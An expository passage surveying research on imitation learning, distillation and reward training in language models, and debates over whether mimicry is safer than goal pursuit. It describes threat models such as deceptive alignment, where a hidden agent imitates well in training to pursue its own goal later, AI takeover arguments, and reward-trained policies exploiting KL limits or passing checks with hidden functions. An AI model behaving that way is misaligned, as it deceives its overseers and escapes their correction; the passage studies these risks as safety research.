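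LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned through on-policy distillation to reason more briefly from a teacher version of itself, with no reward for correct answers and no loss of performance. But a technical note, *On Policy Distillation* (2026), summarises a study that found token-by-token grading surprisingly brittle on long tasks. Thinking Machines' version scores each token only by its own penalty and ignores its effect on later tokens, although the company's own tests found no benefit from including those effects.

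### When the rules change

All these comparisons test models on problems similar to those they trained on. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, changed the rules after training. In one task, a model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city, given as compass points in training and as left and right in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. Further tests changed the cards' colour or the city but kept the rules.

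The researchers first gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some fine-tuning, then continued with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal computation:

| Test | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
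| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, red instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

(The figures for navigation with new directions count individual steps.)

None of the theorems covered so far explains this difference. A model that always counts a jack as 10 would fit the demonstrations perfectly and earn full reward during reinforcement learning, so neither kind of training penalises it for ignoring the rule in the prompt. The guarantees for cloning also assume that test situations come from the same distribution as the demonstrations.

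The starting model already got 80.8% of the text navigation steps right under the new rule, so fine-tuning destroyed an existing ability. Thinking Machines observed a milder form of the same damage when it fine-tuned a model on the model's own responses. Cloning should change nothing in that case, because the student already matches the expert, but the model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that each small batch differs by chance from the model's true distribution, and that these differences gradually push the model away from its original behaviour.

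Reinforcement learning had limits too. Without initial fine-tuning, every run on the card game failed because the base model's output was too rambling for the checker to extract an answer to reward. Reinforcement learning also couldn't restore performance under the new rule when it started from a model with too much fine-tuning. Chu and colleagues also let the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. The score under the new card values rose by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one. The benefit of reinforcement learning therefore came partly from practice at correcting mistakes.

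*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training examples to narrow the generalisation gap. If better examples are enough to narrow it, poor generalisation isn't inherent to imitation.

### Whether reward training adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model already sometimes produces. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that current methods mostly make those responses more frequent. They measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

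A hypothetical example with two equally common types of problem shows why the choice of k matters. The base model solves one type 5% of the time and the other 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first type 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its accuracy on a single attempt rises from 3% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model solves about 96% of problems and the trained model only 50%.

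Across the models and benchmarks they tested, Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

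Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K school mathematics problems the models could solve. The base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model did so for 23. Reduced variety in the trained models' output explains only part of the result, because they still did worse than the base model when a higher sampling temperature made their output equally varied.

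A standard formula accounts for the first half of this finding. If training maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, and the base model solves a problem with probability p, the ideal result solves it with probability

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This is 60% when p = 1% and β = 0.2, but it remains 0 when p = 0. Reward training under this objective reweights the base model's responses, much as a low temperature does, but towards correct responses rather than common ones.

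But the same formula never gives less than p, so ideal training would not lower pass@k on any problem. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured must come from something else, such as the limited number of samples or the sharing of one set of weights across all problems. In their experiments, adding a small KL penalty gave a much lower pass@128.

A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, by contrast, scored well above its base model at every k. This makes sense, because a teacher's text can contain arguments that the student would almost never write. The result doesn't contradict the 2023 experiments, which mostly concerned facts and used much less suitable data.

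Other researchers accept part of the argument. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes R1-Zero's success partly to pre-training, which allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Thinking Machines agrees that the base model must sometimes succeed at the start, but argues that a model can reach an answer without having a good strategy, and that training can still refine the strategy. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the conclusion of Yue and colleagues, claiming that training with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond that of its base model.

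Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods. They leave open whether much longer training would change the result, and suggest that tasks with several rounds of interaction might produce new strategies. Pass@256 also measures a model's potential more than its usefulness, unless something can check all 256 answers.

### Why reward training helps with the same data

When the reward comes from people's preferences, developers usually fit a reward model to pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it was fitted to, and sampling more text from the language model adds none. It is also puzzling that developers use a reward model, since fitting the language model directly to the preferences seems simpler.

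Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions the two approaches give the same policy. Suppose people prefer response x to response y 80% of the time. The usual statistical model of preferences is

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x)))

so the fitted rewards satisfy r(x) − r(y) = log 4. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness then makes each response's probability proportional to e^r, which makes x four times as probable as y. The direct method uses log π(x) in place of r(x). It fits log π(x) − log π(y) = log 4, and x is again four times as probable as y.

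Their Theorem 2.2 extends this to any data, provided the reward models and policies can represent the same functions and training finds the exact optimum. Theorem 2.4 gives a similar result for demonstrations. It shows that a variant of SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer the expert's text to its own samples, has the same average update as ordinary fine-tuning.

The two-stage method usually does better in practice. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise text, using the same optimiser for both approaches. They found evidence against several explanations, including that the whole advantage comes from staying closer to the original model or from fitting the reward model to more varied data.

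Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. A few short rules are enough to check a completed sudoku, but filling one in takes a search. Similarly, a limited set of preferences may be enough to identify a simple checker. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that are best for some simple checker, whereas the direct method searches among all policies. Joshi and colleagues' work on questions with many correct answers relies on a similar asymmetry between marking rules and policies. The equivalence is a theorem, but this explanation is a hypothesis, which Swamy and colleagues describe as the one with the least evidence against it.

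The puzzle does not arise for R1-Zero, because a checker that marks new responses against known answers adds information that a log of demonstrations does not contain. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 responses each, so it used about 5.3 million of these marks.

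## Whether mimicry is safer than pursuing goals

A teacher's ability limits what a faithful imitator can achieve, and the teacher's conduct limits the harm the imitator can do. A learner that pursues a goal has neither limit. It can find better answers than any teacher showed it, which is how reward training improved language models. But it can also exploit errors in the goal, like the cart that learned speed as its goal and dropped its parcel.

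In *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. A copycat would not scheme to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place, and nobody has to describe the user's goals correctly to get this protection. But the protection depends on how the user behaves, so a copy of a clerk who takes bribes would also take bribes.

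Christiano makes sense of "in its place" by imagining the user operating the system by remote control. The user would know things that the system's sensors don't record, so the system has to predict the user's actions from the sensor readings alone. Christiano doesn't consider this a serious problem, but the four doors example showed that a system can make such predictions accurately and still perform badly.

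### When exact copying is impossible

Christiano's main objection in *Against mimicry* concerns a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person takes about 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. In the other 5% of attempts, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. We would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but the person never does this, so a slow success counts as a mismatch while a failure sometimes matches.

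The table compares three ways the robot could behave, treating its failures as identical to the person's.

| Measure | Always stacks slowly | Fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | Always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that robot and person do the same thing | 0% | 0.25% | 5% |
| KL divergence of the robot from the person | Infinite | Infinite | 3.0 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 2 | 1.9 | 1.55 |
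| Accuracy of the best judge at telling them apart from one attempt | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Piles completed | 100% | 95% | 0% |

A robot that always fails is the best imitation on the first three measures. Christiano adds that it is also the hardest to distinguish from the person, but a judge scored only on accuracy does equally well against the robot in the middle column.

More data or a better estimator than log loss would not help here, because even the closest candidate is useless. Christiano concludes that when exact imitation is impossible, the result depends on how the system approximates it. The promise that the system won't do anything its user wouldn't do no longer holds, and keeping it would be undesirable in this case because the right behaviour is something the user never does.

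### Falling back on a score

The obvious response is to maximise something after all, and Christiano describes two versions. The system could infer what the person is trying to achieve and pursue that outcome, or it could choose actions to maximise a rater's score for how well they reproduce the intended behaviour. Slow stacking would do well under either. He calls this response sensible and the only one researchers really understand, but he would like to avoid some of the problems that come with maximisation.

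Eliezer Yudkowsky describes one such problem in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Suppose a system earns reward for writing programs that solve a Rubik's cube. It is easy to check that a program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as use the computer's memory to send radio signals. Training therefore favours any program that passes the check, including one with hidden extra functions. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would avoid this problem, because its programs would have only the properties of the programmer's own.

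In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano argues that the key problem with imitation is that copying someone is often harder than achieving the same goal by other means. He expects this difficulty to stay much the same as AI systems become more capable. According to *How common is imitation?*, imitation-based methods are more likely to stop working as they scale up than to become dangerous, and developers would then replace or supplement them. This change would still matter for safety if the replacement pursued a badly chosen goal.

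### Demonstrations that a machine can copy

Another approach is to change the demonstrations. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano describes a game between a person, Hugh, and two AI systems, Arthur and Eva. Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, and Eva guesses who made each attempt. Hugh has to complete the task every time, but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur. Arthur knows nothing about the task and learns only to pass for Hugh.

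In the block-stacking task, Eva could identify Hugh by his fast stacking, which Arthur, the robot, can't copy. Hugh would therefore learn to stack slowly enough for Arthur to copy him. If Arthur dropped the pile, Eva would identify it at once, because Hugh never fails, so Arthur would learn to avoid dropping it.

Christiano says the result matches the "intersection" of the two players' abilities, which can be much weaker than either player. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, a system limited to the intersection can't move at all. The game also requires Eva to distinguish success from failure and Hugh to understand what gives him away. Its safety advantage is that only Hugh chooses actions for their effects on the world, while the two AI systems' goals concern only Eva's guesses. Christiano therefore thinks a carefully engineered catastrophe is much less likely,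 but he calls the scheme a partial solution that still needs a way to grow beyond the intersection.

### Imitating a person who has help

Christiano proposes making an imitator more capable by having it imitate a person who has help from AI. In the example in *Against mimicry*, a person uses one AI system to carry out basic motions and combines them into a complex task. A second system learns to imitate the person and helper together. It can then help the person produce harder demonstrations, and the process repeats. Giving the person help is called amplification, and the imitation step is a form of distillation.

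Christiano compares this process to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. AlphaGo searches through possible continuations to find better moves than its network's first guess. The network learns to predict those moves, and the next search starts from the improved network. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano suggests that a series of such steps could far exceed human ability, although each step only imitates. He says it is a big open question whether the process can make full use of an AI system's abilities.

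Yudkowsky objects that AlphaGo has an external check, because the rules of Go determine who won, and that a process without one can improve only until the person's own judgement stops improving. Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for as long as they like, but he believes people would eventually reach good enough answers that way.

A second objection is that a system made of trustworthy parts may not itself be trustworthy. Yudkowsky imagines many well-meaning people who each spend one day carrying out small steps of a calculation. Their good intentions can't influence the result, because none of them can tell what the calculation is for. Christiano accepts that such a group could carry out a harmful plan, but argues that harmful behaviour comes from particular optimisation pressures. He aims to start with agents that lack these pressures and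 combine them without adding any. The two disagree about whether difficult thinking can be divided this way, and Christiano hopes to settle the question with experiments on simple tasks.

Yudkowsky also asks how quickly imitation becomes unsafe as it becomes less exact. He would still trust a copy of Christiano whose only difference was a slightly lower IQ. He wouldn't extend that trust to a copy that merely passed for human, because passing wouldn't rule out harms that human judges fail to notice. He expects exact imitation to be very demanding, just as playing Go so much like the master Shusaku that a scholar couldn't tell the difference is harder than beating him. Christiano doesn't think perfect imitation is plausible either. His plan relies on a smarter overseer that can examine how the weaker system reached its decisions, and on methods for finding situations in which that system would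 behave badly.

### Whether copying a planner produces a planner

David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) gives a reason to worry even about an imitator that predicts well. People plan, so a flexible model that learns to predict their decisions should learn something like their planning process, but probably not exactly the right one. For example, a person might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while the model learns to plan in the same way without the limit. Through such errors, the model may learn to plan for goals that people don't share, and a capable planner with the wrong goals could be dangerous. Krueger adds that the errors might be harmless, that engineers could restrict the model to discourage planning, and that he is very uncertain how much the problem matters.

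Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the opposite view. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and allowed extinction would be a very poor imitation of a human, whereas training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from one. They then answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would nevertheless be likely to cause extinction:

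| Argument and its origin | The alleged danger | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director (Yudkowsky) | A part of the system that decides what to think about seizes resources to improve its predictions | That part has only ever affected its own computation, so it has no reason to believe it can affect anything else |
| Cartesian demon (Christiano) | The system suspects that intelligent beings are generating its data, and reproduces errors they planted | The same data have a simpler explanation without the beings |
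| Simplicity of optimality (Krueger) | "Achieve X" is simpler than "achieve X as a human would" | Human data show that people don't act optimally |
| Character destiny (Gwern Branwen) | The system takes itself for the AI in a story about an AI takeover | A human author's story contains no plan that would work in reality |
| Rational subroutine (Yudkowsky) | Predicting people who plan requires a planner, which seeks control | The planner's output helps predict a person's plan, and nothing carries the plan out |
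| Deceptive alignment (Evan Hubinger and colleagues) | A hidden agent imitates well during training so that it can pursue its own goal later | The agent would not know about training, and training would wear it away |

Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano considers his own argument only possibly correct and that Branwen considers his merely plausible. The arguments of Krueger and of Hubinger and colleagues seem the hardest to dismiss, because they require only that a learner fit its data with simple internal mechanisms.

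To assess the reply to Krueger, suppose a description of unlimited planning is 20 bits shorter than one of human planning. This gives unlimited planning an initial advantage of about a million to one. If each decision that distinguishes the two is twice as probable under human planning, 20 such decisions cancel that advantage, and 20 more make human planning about a million times as probable as unlimited planning. An imitator with plenty of data should therefore reject unlimited planning.

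However, the calculation assumes that the recordings include decisions on which the two kinds of planner would differ, and in a short task they may act in the same way. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to explain its whole dataset, and that a model which plans like a human in most contexts and without limit in a few would be needlessly complicated. This argument is convincing for situations like those in the data, but less so for a system with powers that no person has had, because no recording shows what a person would do with them. A neural network might also learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning, and during that stage of training it could behave unlike a person.

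Cohen and Hutter give two reasons not to expect deceptive alignment. The first is that a part of a network that helps with one prediction doesn't need to represent anything after that prediction, let alone its own future use outside training. This reason seems weaker for language models because their training text describes how developers train language models, although a model can predict such text without applying it to itself.

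The second reason is that during training, the hidden agent's only useful decision is to approve the output of the part of the network that imitates. A component that always answers "yes" would do this equally well, so training should gradually replace the agent or use its parameters for something else. Cohen and Hutter say this "is not a knockdown argument". It depends on the network's design, and it is more complicated when the agent and the imitating part share parameters. They also point out that Hubinger and colleagues based their original examples on reinforcement learning.

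### Adding reward training to an imitator

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion doesn't cover systems trained on reward, which now include most leading language models. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, distinguishes predicting what agents will do from making predictions to influence what happens. It warns that training on human feedback pushes a model towards influence, because it rewards outputs for their effect on the people judging them.

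To keep the benefits of imitation, developers often limit a reward-trained model's KL divergence from the imitator it started as. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this limit can fail because the imitator only approximates the person. Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but the imitator, due to its uncertainty, assigns a probability of 1 in 22,000 to pressing it. A policy that always presses the button has a KL divergence of log 22,000, or about 10, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person.

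Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the data and favours simple ones. The imitator can't rule out that the person behaves as recorded until some new event occurs and then maximises reward, because this explanation fits all the data until the event happens. After the event, a reward-seeking policy can adopt this behaviour, and its KL divergence from the imitator depends mainly on how simple the event and the goal are to describe. More training data help only because the simplest events occur in them and are no longer new, so the safe KL limit grows extremely slowly. The theorem lends some support to Krueger's concern, because reward training can select simple, inhuman behaviour that an imitator may give only a tiny probability.

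Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of this reasoning with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and a model trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The more positive the student's replies were, the more reward the teacher received. The teacher's total KL divergence from plain Mixtral could not exceed a set limit. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, because plain Mixtral is also likely to stay silent once a conversation has gone quiet. With a limit of 10, the teacher was silent less consistently.

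Another language model judged plain Mixtral the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the first version and 85% with the second. A silent teacher is harmless. The experiment also didn't test the claim that the policies with the highest reward are simple because they are optimal, but it does show that a limit on how far a policy may depart from an imitator can permit behaviour that the humans it imitates would hardly ever show.

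### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that asks for help instead of guessing. It weights possible models of the demonstrator by how well they have predicted the demonstrator's choices. It learns only from actions the demonstrator chose, so its own past actions can't cause latching.

At each decision, the imitator ranks the models by weight. A model counts as a leading one if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number that the engineer sets. The imitator then uses these probabilities:

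P(imitator takes action a) = min over leading models of P(a | model)

P(imitator asks) = 1 − sum of these minimums over all actions

For example, suppose one leading model assigns a probability of 0.9 to left and 0.1 to right, while another assigns 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.1. In the remaining 20% of cases, the demonstrator chooses.

This rule limits how much likelier a bad action becomes. If the true model is among the leading ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The demonstrator also acts when asked, so an action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's, where θ is the probability of asking. In the example, a one-in-a-million probability rises to at most 1.2 in a million. Over many decisions, however, these factors multiply. If θ stayed at 20% for 100 decisions,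 the combined factor could reach about 80 million, so the guarantee is useful only if θ falls.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that it does. Let w be the true model's initial weight and |A| the number of actions. The true model is always among the leading ones with probability at least 1 − α/w, and

expected sum of θ³ over all decisions ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

The imitator may never stop asking, but it asks less and less often. With two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the true model stays on the leading list with probability at least 99%. The bound on the sum is then about 5 × 10¹¹, so the imitator could still ask 10% of the time for 500 trillion decisions.

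The final theorem in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* bounds the probability that a bad event happens while the true model is on the list. The paper explains that the bound goes to zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, not as the period of time gets longer. With the same numbers and 100 decisions, the bound falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about 10^(−74,000), so it is not useful for ordinary small risks. It does rule out events that the demonstrator would never cause, unless the true model drops off the list, which has a probability of at most 1%.

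The imitator did far better than these bounds in a simulation of a travel agent choosing restaurants for three demanding clients. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or in roughly 4% of the cases where a client needed a recommendation. A client would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes, but none did in 20 runs.

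Unlike the guarantees for cloning and DAgger, these theorems don't assume that episodes restart, so they apply to a driver with only one car to crash. They require other assumptions:

- The list of models must contain the demonstrator's true policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that this is unrealistic in many settings.
- The engineer has to set α well below w without knowing w.
- For the bounds on events, an action must have the same effect whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. The block-stacking robot fails this test, because it can't carry out the person's fast movements.
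- The demonstrator must remain available and answer before it is too late.

Other researchers have found that asking for help can't work without some assumption about the mentor who gives it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner whose overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each decision. If each decision is 99.9% safe, the chance of getting through a thousand of them without catastrophe is about 37%. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a standard online learner could learn, an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the mentor's safety while the share of decisions on which it asks falls to zero. The method in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking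 for Help* (2025) asks when the current state is too far from the relevant states it has already asked about.

The cautious imitator could also make reward training safer. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose measuring the KL limit against it rather than an ordinary imitator. As long as the true model is on the leading list, this limit is at least as strict as one measured against the person. If even one leading model gives zero probability to the person pressing the button, no finite limit allows the trained system to press it. The system would sometimes have to stop and ask, and the limit would also exclude some useful behaviour that no human would think of. The ideal version takes too much computation to run, and nobody yet knows how best to approximate it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend this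 where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss an important hypothesis about what the person would do.
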